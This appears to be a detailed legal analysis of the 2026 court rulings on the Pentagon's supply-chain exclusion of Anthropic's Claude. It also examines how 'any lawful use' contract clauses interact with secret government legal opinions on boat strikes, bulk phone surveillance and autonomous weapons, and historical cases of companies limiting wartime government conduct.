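Two federal courts have reached opposite results on whether the government could punish Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon's terms. In August 2026 a district judge in California held that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for publicly criticizing it. A month later a divided appeals court in Washington held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because of a contract dispute, and that the law allowed this. The courts reviewed different government actions under different statutes, so both rulings can be in force at once. For now, civilian agencies can use Claude, while the Pentagon can exclude it from its supply chain.

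### Why there are two cases

On March 3 Hegseth invoked Section 3252 and Section 4713. A company can contest an exclusion under Section 4713 only by petitioning the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. Anthropic filed a petition there and also sued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California over the Section 3252 designation, Trump's order to every federal agency, and Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing any business with the company.

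Anthropic therefore had to win both cases to get back into the Pentagon's supply chain. A win in California could allow civilian agencies to use Claude, but could not lift the Section 4713 exclusion.

### The two statutes

Congress passed both laws to protect government computer systems from compromised suppliers. Section 3252 dates from 2010, when Congress worried that a globalized technology industry had left the Pentagon open to attack. Section 4713 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

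| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| With what result | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system's function, use or operation | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product's function, use or operation, or the information on it |
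| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary to reduce the risk, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same two findings, and a list of the kinds of exclusion the agency may use |
| Other steps | The secretary consults procurement officials and tells congressional committees which milder measures he considered. Pentagon regulations add a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence | The agency head gives the supplier notice and a chance to respond first, but may delay both if an urgent national security interest requires it |
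| What the government can exclude | The supplier's products from contracts and subcontracts for national security systems, such as those for intelligence, command or weapons | The supplier from the agency's contracts for covered information technology, and from subcontracts for that work |

The 2018 wording helped the Pentagon. "Any person" is broader than "an adversary", and "manipulate", unlike "subvert", can describe harmless activity. But both definitions begin with "sabotage" and include "maliciously", so it isn't obvious that Congress meant either law to cover a supplier that states its terms openly.

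Neither statute covers a contractor's unrelated work, and in the California case the Justice Department described the Section 3252 designation as narrower still. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the department said the designation would matter only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on a Pentagon project, and that contractors could even use Claude under a general license to write software for a national security system. The Pentagon could still tell contractors to avoid Claude under some other authority.

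### The first orders

On March 26 Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction that temporarily blocked all three actions in the California case. In its opinion, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) noted that the government had never before applied the supply-chain label to a domestic company, and that Trump's order barred even the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully switching to another supplier.

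The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but did not ask for an emergency order. Both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

Anthropic did worse in Washington, where the D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the Section 4713 exclusion while it considered the case, but agreed to hear the case quickly. Its order referred to "an active military conflict". The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes the order as calling Anthropic's refusal the "impetus" for Hegseth's decision. Two of the judges later relied on much the same view to reject the company's free speech claim.

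### The August ruling for Anthropic

By July both sides in the California case had agreed that Lin could decide it on the written record, without a trial, according to Parloff, who covered the hearing for Lawfare. On August 27 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims, though not against every agency it had sued.

#### Retaliation for speech

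The First Amendment bars the government from punishing people for protected speech. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in such speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response.

Lin disagreed with the government's argument that the dispute involved only a contract negotiation and no speech. Amodei had publicly discussed what limits should apply to the government's use of powerful AI, and the Supreme Court has held that contract talks can raise matters of great public concern. The government did not contest that its actions would discourage speech.

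Lin found evidence of the motive in what officials had written. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology" in his post, and Michael had complained in his memorandum that the company had "opted to publicly spat with DoW". Trump and Hegseth had both accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military, which Lin took to mean public pressure, because the private talks had been respectful. This is one of her weaker inferences, since Trump went straight on to accuse Anthropic of trying to force the Pentagon to obey its terms of service, which sounds more like a complaint about the contract.

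The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin found that it had not proved this. The Pentagon had long accepted the two restrictions, and it did not raise a designation until the dispute became public. It also feared a tampered update whatever the contract said, and Lin inferred from this that signing alone would not have spared Anthropic punishment.

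Courts give the government more freedom to respond to speech when it acts as an employer or a customer. Lin thought this more lenient test did not apply because the government had done far more than end a contract, as a customer might. She added that the government would lose even under that test, since a ban that covered agencies with no security role had little to do with the risk of a poisoned military model.

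At the hearing, Lin asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. The government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

#### Notice before punishment

Lin also found that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment, which requires fair procedure before the government takes away certain rights. A company has a right to be considered for federal contracts, though not to receive one. Before the government removes that right and damages the company's reputation, it normally has to give its reasons and let the company respond.

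Lin relied partly on a ruling that the D.C. Circuit had issued nine days earlier. The appeals court held that, without a specific need for urgency, the Pentagon should have given a company called Hesai notice and the unclassified evidence before publicly labeling it a "Chinese military company".

Advance notice might have changed the result in Anthropic's case, because the company could have corrected Michael's warning about its access to deployed models. Lin saw no urgency that would excuse the failure to give notice. The Pentagon decides when to install a new model, so it could have delayed updates while it heard from the company. Secrecy didn't prevent it from sharing its reasons either, since the government later filed its entire administrative record on the court's public docket.

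#### "Adversary" and sabotage

Michael had written that Anthropic's "unreasonably restrictive terms" gave the company an operational veto, and that this met Section 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk. Lin held that the definition covers hidden attacks, not a supplier's open position on contract terms. The Pentagon had taken a similar view in 2012, when its instructions for applying the law described a danger from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

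The government replied that Anthropic's hostility made sabotage more likely. Lin did not see how a stubborn negotiating position and one awkward question about an operation justified a fear that the company would poison its models. In her view, asking probing questions does not make a vendor a potential adversary, even if the Pentagon stops trusting it. She said even "maximum deference" to the Pentagon's judgment would not change this result, because the government had given no concrete reason to expect sabotage.

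#### Missing steps

Hegseth had declared that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, but nothing in the record showed that he had considered any. His six identical letters to congressional committees omitted the discussion of alternatives that Section 3252 requires. One obvious alternative was to remove Claude under ordinary purchasing rules, and Anthropic had offered to help with the removal. The government argued that those rules would not address the risk of Anthropic as a subcontractor. Lin answered that existing regulations appear to cover risky subcontractors, and that Michael had not raised the problem in his memorandum.

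The risk assessment also came from the wrong official. Pentagon regulations assign it to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. He said his office had taken over such assessments for AI in a reorganization, but the department had not shown that it had amended the regulation. The rule matters because following it would have brought in an official who was not trying to close a deal with the company.

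The government called these errors harmless, partly because Hegseth was committed to his decision. Lin thought he might have changed his mind with fuller information. She also found the designation "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for an agency decision without a reasoned basis, and thought its stated reasons were probably a pretext. The government pointed out that officials may prefer an outcome before they examine the evidence. But in the Supreme Court case it cited, the agency had spent six weeks reconsidering its decision, whereas Michael had produced his memorandum in one business day.

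#### The claim Anthropic lost

Anthropic failed to show that Trump exceeded his constitutional powers when he ordered every agency to stop using its products. It had cited four purchasing statutes only in passing, and under Supreme Court precedent, a president who exceeds his authority under a statute does not necessarily violate the Constitution.

The loss made little practical difference, because Lin had already found the order retaliatory and could stop agencies from carrying it out. She held that nine agencies, including the Pentagon, the State Department and the Treasury, acted unlawfully when they ended their use of Claude. Anthropic lost this claim against five others, such as NASA, because the record did not show that they had made a final decision.

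Lin decided that Anthropic should get a permanent injunction and refused to delay it by a week. The company had estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026, and the government did not contradict this.

### The September ruling for the Pentagon

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's challenge to the Section 4713 exclusion. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao, also a Trump appointee, joined it.

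#### What counts as a supply-chain risk

Anthropic argued that the definition required ill intent because Congress had passed the 2018 law to guard against hostile states and other bad actors. The majority rejected this after examining each verb in the definition. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from a technology trade group, the majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". Neither meaning requires a bad motive, so the majority asked "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

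Under these definitions, a developer can manipulate a model simply by training it, and the developer denies a customer use of the model when that training leads the model to refuse. The Pentagon did not have to show that Anthropic was hostile or had hidden anything.

#### The evidence

Because the Pentagon didn't have to prove intent, it needed much less evidence. The majority relied on Claude's trained restrictions, its past refusals of government requests and the dispute over an overseas operation, which had left the department "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended".

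These facts are better evidence of an unreliable product than of a disloyal supplier, but under the majority's reading, evidence of an unreliable product is enough. Rao had hinted at this at the oral argument in May, when she called the technology "a fundamental black box," Bloomberg Government reported.

The majority also gave the Pentagon "more deference" because the case involved national security assessments. It considered balancing a new technology's risks part of Hegseth's job.

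#### Speech and notice

The majority agreed with Lin that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion seriously harmed the company, but disagreed about what caused the exclusion. In a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a large contract in July 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei called for limits on AI weapons in January 2026. The Pentagon acted against the company only when the talks broke down and Anthropic refused the "all lawful uses" term.

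Katsas did not think Hegseth's insults changed this. He wrote that such rhetoric "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether executive action is lawful, and that Hegseth's post was about the contract anyway. In it, Hegseth called Anthropic's conduct a textbook case of how not "to do business" with the Pentagon and repeated his demand for access for every lawful purpose.

On procedure, the majority held that the Pentagon promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then gave the company a fair chance to contest it. Section 4713 allows notice after an exclusion in urgent cases. The urgency is questionable because the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude. The government could reply that it needed to stop new contracts immediately, even if removing installed software would take months.

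### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, would have ruled for Anthropic on the meaning of the statute. Reason notes that she therefore did not decide the free speech claim.

Henderson read the same definition alongside the record of Congress's intent. She concluded that the law addresses "nefarious actors" and "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". As quoted by CCIA, she also warned that under the majority's view, a contractor would become a supply-chain risk as soon as it was willing and able to enforce a restriction on its product that the department considered unreasonable. She thought this made manipulation "not only a risk but a certainty".

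The word "maliciously" is a good argument for Henderson's reading. If any deliberate control over a product counted as manipulation, introducing an unwanted function would count with or without malice, and Congress would have had no reason to include the word. The majority could answer that Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, and that a supplier might "extract data" for ordinary commercial reasons. But "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage, and readers would normally expect the last item to resemble the others, so Henderson's is the more natural reading of the sentence as a whole.

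### Where the rulings conflict

The courts' readings of the statutes conflict less than their results suggest. Lin interpreted a definition that includes the word "adversary," which the statute before the D.C. Circuit does not use, so another judge could agree with both courts. But the two definitions share several verbs. Lin read those verbs as describing covert attacks, which would be hard to reconcile with the D.C. Circuit majority's view that openly restricting a product is enough.

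The courts disagree more directly about speech, partly because they placed the burden of proof on different parties. Lin required the government to show that it would have acted anyway, whereas the D.C. Circuit majority required Anthropic to show that its speech had caused the exclusion. The difference matters because Amodei's February 26 statement both refused a contract term and criticized the government, so it is hard to tell which provoked the response.

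The courts also reviewed different government actions. Lin considered Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors together with the designation, and she took their breadth as part of the evidence that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the Pentagon's decision about its own supply chain.

The majority better explains why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude. The department had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and acted when the company rejected a contract term the department considered essential. But Lin's explanation fits the other measures much better, because a contract dispute does not explain why the federal housing finance agency had to drop Claude or why a defense contractor could not use it for a customer service chatbot.

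The security label is harder to explain. According to Bot Mutiny, the Pentagon drew its reasons for the Section 4713 exclusion largely from Michael's memorandum. Lin quoted passages in which Michael cited Anthropic's public statements as a reason to distrust the company. Based on the majority's timeline, the Pentagon probably would not have excluded Anthropic if it had accepted the term, but the public criticism could still have contributed to the decision.

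Lin stressed what Anthropic cannot do to the technology after delivery, and the majority stressed what it can do beforehand. These facts are compatible, but the two courts disagreed about how much evidence the government needs before a court defers to its fears. Lin wanted some concrete reason to expect sabotage, while the majority was willing to let the Pentagon act on uncertainty about whether Claude would do what it was asked.

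Both courts accept that the Pentagon may choose another supplier. Lin wrote that it is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and the majority held that the First Amendment did not require the Pentagon to continue a relationship it considered dangerous. If the Pentagon had let its contracts with Anthropic end and bought from a competitor, Anthropic would probably have had no case in either court.

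Neither court decided whether Anthropic's two restrictions were wise or whether the Pentagon was wise to reject them. Lin's ruling does not require the government to accept a supplier's terms. The majority's ruling does not establish that Claude is ready for autonomous warfare or that the law adequately protects Americans from AI surveillance.

### The request for a rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that Hegseth skipped the advance notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's and with earlier decisions of the Supreme Court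 and the D.C. Circuit. The alleged conflicts with those earlier decisions probably matter more, because Lin, a trial judge in California, cannot bind an appeals court in Washington. The Pentagon declined to comment.

"Virtually unchecked" is an exaggeration, but the concern is reasonable. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so under the majority's definitions the Pentagon could call almost any of them a supply-chain risk. The secretary would still have to find in writing that an exclusion was necessary and that milder measures were not reasonably available. That requirement will not restrain him much if courts accept his findings without asking for evidence.

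Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that the ruling could also make contractors more careful about publicizing disputes with the Pentagon. The majority held that the Pentagon had not punished Anthropic for speaking, but a contractor's lawyers may still advise it to keep a disagreement private. CCIA argues that the court has turned a defense against foreign espionage into a possible means of coercing suppliers. CCIA represents an industry that would benefit from a narrower law, but its reading of the opinion closely follows Henderson's.

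Kevin Frazier (2026), in the Lawfare article *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objected that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, even though the record of what Congress said suggests it had different threats in mind. He accepts that such records cannot settle a case by themselves, and many judges distrust them. But a dictionary can only list the possible meanings of "manipulate", and the judges still had to work out which one Congress meant.

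Thayer argued that Lin's ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses, but he agreed with her that "national security cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review".

Thayer's was the only outside brief supporting the government in the original appeal, while fifteen supported Anthropic, including briefs from former military leaders, 149 former judges, civil liberties organizations, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. The imbalance shows that the case worried a wide range of people outside the company, but their briefs did not persuade the majority.

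The full court had not announced a decision on the petition by November 20, when Morse published his prediction of a rehearing. He based it on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favored the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and full-court rehearings are rare, so his prediction is far from certain.

If the full court agrees to rehear the case, it will normally set aside the panel's judgment. The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude would remain in force unless the judges also suspended it, which the panel refused to do in April. In California, the Ninth Circuit appeal that the parties paused concerns only Lin's temporary order from March. To overturn her August ruling, the government would have to challenge it separately.

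## What does a "lawful use" clause permit when the government changes its reading of the law?

Neither court had to decide what counts as "lawful" under the clause Anthropic refused. Government lawyers usually answer that question first, and they can change their answer without a new statute, a court ruling or a contract amendment. A supplier that signs an "any lawful use" clause may therefore be agreeing to uses that the government considers illegal at the time of signing.

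### How a new reading takes effect

A new reading of the law often begins when the White House or a department asks the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) whether it may do something. Watzel, a senior OLC lawyer, explained under oath that agencies by "custom and practice" follow the office's advice about what is legal, then decide for themselves whether to act (*Declaration of Ryan Watzel*, 2026). He concluded that OLC does not make policy. But when the office changes an answer from no to yes, it gives officials a new option.

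Trump's 2025 order on legal opinions made the custom stricter. A military lawyer can still object internally but cannot act on a contrary view once the president or the attorney general has ruled.

These readings do not bind courts or companies. A company may read a statute differently, and a judge might agree, but getting a ruling is hard. Under an ordinary federal contract, a government contracting officer decides a dispute first. The company can appeal, but it normally has to keep performing in the meantime. Secrecy can also prevent a ruling. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), a dispute over a canceled stealth aircraft, the Supreme Court gave neither side relief because the courts could not examine a key defense without exposing state secrets.

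People outside the contract have even more trouble challenging the government's reading of the law. If the reading is secret, they may never learn about it. Even if they do, to sue they have to show that it harmed them personally and persuade a judge to hear a case about military operations.

OLC chooses which opinions to publish. In January 2026 the Justice Department released a heavily redacted memorandum on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro (Pompilio, 2026, *Trump Administration Releases Legal Opinion on Maduro Capture, Attacks on Venezuela*). In August OLC published *Applicability of Executive Privilege to Presidential Communications with Private Advisers*, an opinion for the president's own lawyer. Watzel defended keeping other advice secret, arguing that officials who expected publication might ask for vaguer oral advice or not ask at all. That concern is reasonable,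 but secrecy means a supplier may be unable to tell that the practical meaning of its contract has changed.

### The strikes on alleged drug boats

For decades the United States treated drug smuggling at sea as a crime. The Coast Guard stopped boats, arrested the people on board, seized the drugs, and used force only in limited circumstances. *The U.S. Military Targets and Destroys Alleged Narcotics Trafficking Vessels* (2026), a case report for the American Society of International Law, explains that this approach was based on the smugglers' status as civilians.

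The Trump administration replaced that reading in 2025. It told Congress that the United States was in a "non-international armed conflict" with drug cartels, meaning a war against a group instead of a state. It called the people on the boats "unlawful combatants" and described drug trafficking as an armed attack. If all these claims are right, the law of armed conflict lets the military kill the people on the boats without first trying to arrest them.

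An *Opinion & Order* by Engelmayer (2026), the federal judge in a lawsuit over the legal advice, gives the dates of the campaign. President Trump authorized military force on July 25, 2025, and Hegseth ordered the strikes on August 5. The military carried out the first strike on September 2. OLC's memorandum on the legal authority for the strikes is dated September 5, three days later.

According to Watzel, the memorandum recorded advice that OLC had given several weeks earlier, at a meeting with lawyers from the White House, the National Security Council and three other agencies. If so, the government got legal advice before it acted. But it was already basing decisions on the new reading before anyone had finished the memorandum explaining it.

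The public learned about the strikes immediately, because Trump announced the first one on social media, but the legal reasoning came out more slowly. Three government officials told The Intercept (2025) that OLC had written a classified opinion intended to shield service members from prosecution. In mid-November 2025 the administration let members of Congress read it. One senator said it was "broad enough to authorize just about anything", according to the American Civil Liberties Union's (ACLU's) *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration’s Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes*. The ACLU is suing for the opinion's release.

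According to the case report, international lawyers outside the administration have overwhelmingly rejected the new reading. An armed conflict with a group normally requires prolonged fighting against an organized force, and selling drugs does not count as fighting, however many people the drugs kill. The administration replied at the United Nations that the cartels are "armed, well organized, and violent", and the Pentagon's chief spokesman said the strikes complied with domestic and international law.

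Pentagon officials also told Congress that they needed to show only that their targets were connected to a designated terrorist organization, even if the connection was "three hops away" from a known member. An analyst could trace such a chain through phone records or travel data, and a language model with access to those records could speed up the work.

The administration also reinterpreted the War Powers Resolution, which gives a president 60 days to get congressional approval for "hostilities". As that deadline approached, the administration told Congress that the strikes did not amount to hostilities. The Obama administration took a similar position on Libya in 2011. The current administration's position does not strictly contradict its claim to be in an armed conflict, because "hostilities" and "armed conflict" come from different bodies of law. But together the two readings let the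 military use lethal force as if it were at war while avoiding the deadline Congress had set.

Court review has been slow. The ACLU and the Center for Constitutional Rights sued in December 2025, seeking only the memorandum's release. On September 30, 2026, Judge Engelmayer ruled that the Pentagon had treated the memorandum as its "effective law and policy" (quoted in the ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale*, 2026). He rejected two of the government's grounds for secrecy, but a privilege for advice to the president might still protect the document. The two sides were still arguing about that privilege on November 20 (Kalmbacher, *ACLU says Trump admin 'abrogated' all its own excuses*, 2026).

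By then the strikes had killed about 234 people. The families of two men from Trinidad and Tobago who were killed in one strike have brought a separate suit. On December 1, in *Congress Has the Authority to Stop Extrajudicial Killings at Sea*, Bert (2026), a retired Coast Guard admiral, was still urging Congress to end the campaign.

### "Relevance" and the nation's phone records

An earlier secret reading of the law concerned surveillance, the subject of Anthropic's other restriction. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed after the September 11 attacks, let the FBI ask a secret court for business records. From 2006 the government had to show reasonable grounds to believe that the records were "relevant" to an authorized investigation. Investigators had ordinarily taken this to mean that particular records were linked to a particular inquiry. A suspect's phone bills would qualify, and those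 of people the suspect had called might too.

In May 2006, Justice Department lawyers persuaded the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to accept a far broader meaning of "relevant". The National Security Agency (NSA) wanted records of nearly every phone call in the country, including the numbers, times and durations but not the conversations. The lawyers argued that all the records were relevant because analysts could find a terrorist's unknown contacts only by searching the whole collection. Phone companies handed over the records under court orders that the judges renewed about every 90 days, after hearing only from the government.

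Some members of Congress knew about this reading but could not describe it in public. Senator Ron Wyden warned in 2011 that Americans would be angry when they found out how the government had interpreted the law. The public learned of it in June 2013, when *The Guardian* published an order to Verizon that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked.

The government then argued publicly that courts had long allowed investigators to demand large sets of records to find the few that mattered. It also noted that Congress had renewed Section 215 in 2010 and 2011, after the government had offered members classified information about the program. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, rejected the legal argument by three votes to two in January 2014. A federal appeals court in New York also rejected it in *ACLU v. Clapper* in May 2015, and Congress voted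 the next month to end bulk collection under Section 215.

The appeals court's decision came nine years after the secret approval, and for seven of those years the public could not debate the program. Still, the phone program had more outside review than the boat strikes, because judges approved it from 2006 onward, and a supplier that had insisted on a court's approval would have gotten it.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

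The Pentagon's main limits on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 edition, which OpenAI's contract cites, requires designers to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and requires realistic testing to show that a weapon works as its operators expect. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack.

Most weapons that choose and attack targets on their own also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before the military fields them. Those officials consider, among other things, whether the weapon can limit its attacks to the area and time its commander intends. The directive exempts some systems from senior approval, including weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected and certain supervised systems that defend bases or ships against sudden attack. If the military need is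 urgent, the deputy secretary can waive the senior approval but not the legal review.

When the Pentagon revises the directive, a 2023 statute requires it to tell the congressional defense committees within 30 days, but it does not have to tell suppliers. The department could also keep the wording and decide that less human judgment is "appropriate". This would be much harder to notice, and the department might not have to report it to anyone.

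### One memorandum and three clauses

An invented example shows how much the effect of a new reading of the law depends on the contract clause. It is based on a real disagreement about civilians who help an enemy earn money.

During the campaign against the Islamic State, US forces attacked tanker trucks carrying the oil that funded the group's fighting. They regarded the trucks as lawful targets but the drivers as civilians, so before attacking they dropped leaflets urging the drivers to leave. In the Maduro memorandum, however, OLC wrote that civilians can lose their protection by "assisting in war-sustaining activities". Just Security's *The OLC Maduro Memorandum*, an analysis by specialists in the law of armed conflict, found no support for this in the Pentagon's manual. Under the manual, even workers in a munitions factory keep their protection as long as the factory is far from the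 fighting.

Suppose the United States is fighting a militia that funds itself by selling oil. A secret memorandum concludes that the militia's tanker drivers are taking part in hostilities, so the military may attack them directly. The Pentagon wants a language model to find the drivers in drone video and phone records and then direct armed drones against them, without an officer approving each strike. Officials have already approved the weapon under Directive 3000.09. Every clause in the table would have ruled this out before the memorandum, and the table shows how each one applies afterward.

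| Clause | Does the use become allowed? | Who decides? | What would the supplier know? | What if the installed model still refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Any lawful use" | Yes, in the government's view, once officials adopt the memorandum | Government lawyers, unless a court overrules them | Possibly nothing | The supplier has no contractual objection to the use, but the clause alone does not oblige it to retrain the model |
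| A named ban on lethal autonomous warfare | No, unless an officer approves each strike | Each side reads the ban for itself, and a court settles any dispute that reaches it | The rule, but perhaps not that anyone has broken it | The refusal is consistent with the contract |
| Lawful under the rules in force at signing | Disputed | A court, if the dispute gets that far | The old rules, but not the new reading | Each side can argue that the contract supports it |

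The named ban keeps the model from running the strikes alone, but it doesn't protect the drivers if an officer approves each strike. Anthropic's restriction on autonomous warfare limits how a military uses Claude to attack, without limiting whom it attacks. A supplier could add a ban on targeting civilians, but then the parties would have to agree on who counts as a civilian, which is the question answered in the memorandum.

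The clause tied to the law at signing might not protect the drivers, although it appears to. The treaties and customs that protect civilians have not changed since the parties signed, so a government lawyer would say that the memorandum only explains what the law always meant. The Justice Department could have made the same argument about "relevance" in 2006.

The supplier would have a decent reply, because courts usually try to work out what the parties understood when they made a contract. The Pentagon's published manual and the leaflets would be good evidence that both sides regarded tanker drivers as civilians. The supplier's position would be stronger if the contract had fixed the interpretation as well as the law, for example by naming a dated edition of the manual.

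A legal memorandum also does not directly affect the model. Claude or any similar model has probably learned from public sources that tanker drivers are civilians, and it might refuse to help kill them. The operator could tell the model that government lawyers have approved the strikes, but the model could not check this. If it still refused, the Pentagon could switch models, ask the supplier for a retrained version or give the work to people.

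### What could a supplier find out?

A supplier might ask to see any new legal opinion before the Pentagon relies on it. The Pentagon's handling of its memorandum on the boat strikes suggests that it would refuse. Its general counsel swore that only a limited number of senior officials and their lawyers had seen the department's copy. ABC News' *US could be forced to release legal justification for boat strikes* (2026) quotes Engelmayer as saying that a commander could "rigorously follow" the memorandum's guidance without having read it, if someone had passed on the main conclusions. The department is unlikely to show its legal reasoning to a contractor's engineers if it gives its own commanders only the conclusions.

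OpenAI's cleared engineers might still notice a new kind of work, such as analysts compiling lists of truck drivers, and they could ask why. The answer might be that the lawyers had approved it. Under an "any lawful use" clause, that would probably settle the matter, because the supplier has agreed to let someone else decide what is lawful.

A supplier could more realistically ask for notice that the government has adopted a new reading in a particular area, without the reasoning. The supplier could then object, renegotiate or decline to supply the next version. The government could reasonably worry that even this notice would reveal a planned operation. It could limit that risk by telling only a few people at the supplier who have security clearances, but they could not explain the problem to colleagues who don't.

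### Is collecting everyone's records "mass surveillance"?

A ban on a named practice, such as "mass surveillance of Americans", avoids disputes over what the law means, but people can still disagree about what the ban covers. For example, the NSA's phone program held records of most Americans' calls, which most people would call mass surveillance. But the program sounds almost targeted as officials described it. They stressed that the NSA did not listen to the calls and that in 2012 analysts had searched the records using fewer than 300 starting numbers.

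Each search reached far more numbers than the one it started from, because analysts could follow a chain of calls for up to three hops. If every number had 75 new contacts, one search would reach more than 420,000 numbers at the third hop (75 × 75 × 75). A ban that covered only the people analysts set out to investigate would leave out nearly everyone whose number the search reached.

Drafters can reduce the uncertainty by stating whether surveillance includes collecting data or only searching it, which kinds of data the ban covers, and how many people a search may include. But precise limits are easier to work around. If a contract allowed searches of up to 10,000 people, an agency could run several searches of 9,000. Still, the government can fairly object to a vague ban, because analysts who are unsure what it covers might avoid legitimate work on foreign threats when some Americans appear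 in the data.

The term "lethal autonomous warfare" has a similar problem. If an officer has ten minutes to approve 100 names chosen by a model, a person has formally made each decision, with an average of six seconds for each. A supplier that wants more human review than this has to say how much time and information the officer needs.

### When the law changes for good reasons

A clause tied to the law at signing would also exclude later restrictions that most people would welcome. For example, Congress tightened surveillance law in 2015. A contract signed in 2014 and tied only to the law at that time would have kept the looser standard. The new statute would still have bound the government, but the supplier could not have enforced it through the contract. Requiring a use to be lawful both at signing and when it happens would fix this.

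This double test does not help when the law becomes more permissive for good reasons. Congress might decide, after public hearings, to let the armed forces use phone location data to find earthquake survivors. The contract would still impose the old rule until the supplier agreed to change it. Getting that agreement would usually be easy. OpenAI and the Pentagon, for example, amended their agreement within days in March 2026. But a supplier could refuse, and so block a choice that elected legislators had made publicly. An "any lawful use" clause avoids this problem because the permitted uses change automatically with the law, whether the change comes from Congress in public or from OLC in secret.

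A contract could let the government rely on new statutes and published court decisions as they come, but hold it to its earlier public position on everything else until it discloses a new one. The government would probably object that it cannot fight a war under an outdated reading while it waits to declassify a better one. Suppliers would also sign on different dates, so one company's contract might allow a commander to use its model for a task that another's would not. And even this kind of contract would have allowed the Section 215 reading once the court published its reasoning in 2013, two years before the appeals court found the reading wrong.

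## Have private companies limited government conduct in wartime before?

American companies have refused, limited or cut off services that governments wanted in wartime several times since 2001. Four of the best-known cases concern surveillance or combat, the subjects of Anthropic's two restrictions. The surveillance cases involve phone companies, which had to decide whether to join a secret program after the September 11 attacks, and Microsoft, which sold cloud storage to an Israeli surveillance unit. The combat cases involve Google, which had to decide whether to keep analyzing drone footage for the Pentagon, and SpaceX, which controlled much of Ukraine's battlefield internet.

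Four selected cases cannot show how often refusal works. All four reached the press, but a company that quietly refuses or agrees may leave no public record.

### The phone companies after September 11

On October 4, 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to collect communications inside the United States without court orders. The agency wanted international calls and emails linked to al-Qaeda, along with bulk records of who had contacted whom. The administration relied on the president's powers under Article II of the Constitution, although the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act normally required a special court's approval.

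The NSA needed the companies because they owned the switches and cables. A leaked 2009 working draft by the NSA's inspector general describes how the agency recruited them but doesn't name them. Soon after the attacks, two firms had asked the agency how they could help. Within days of Bush's authorization, three firms with access to about 81% of calls into and out of the country had agreed to take part. NSA staff told companies that participation was voluntary.

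The companies knew what they were handing over, but they relied mainly on the government's assurance that this was legal. The NSA sent them 147 letters asking for help between 2001 and 2006. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 Amendments Act of 2007* (2007), a report on the bill that proposed immunity for the companies, found that every letter described the program as authorized by the president. All but one also stated that the attorney general had found it lawful.

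The exception came in March 2004, when the White House counsel approved the program in the attorney general's place because the Office of Legal Counsel had just concluded that the law prohibited the bulk collection of internet records. A company lawyer who compared the letters could have seen that a different official had approved the program, but not why. Bush ended the internet collection about a week later, and in July the surveillance court approved a replacement that gave the NSA essentially the same authority.

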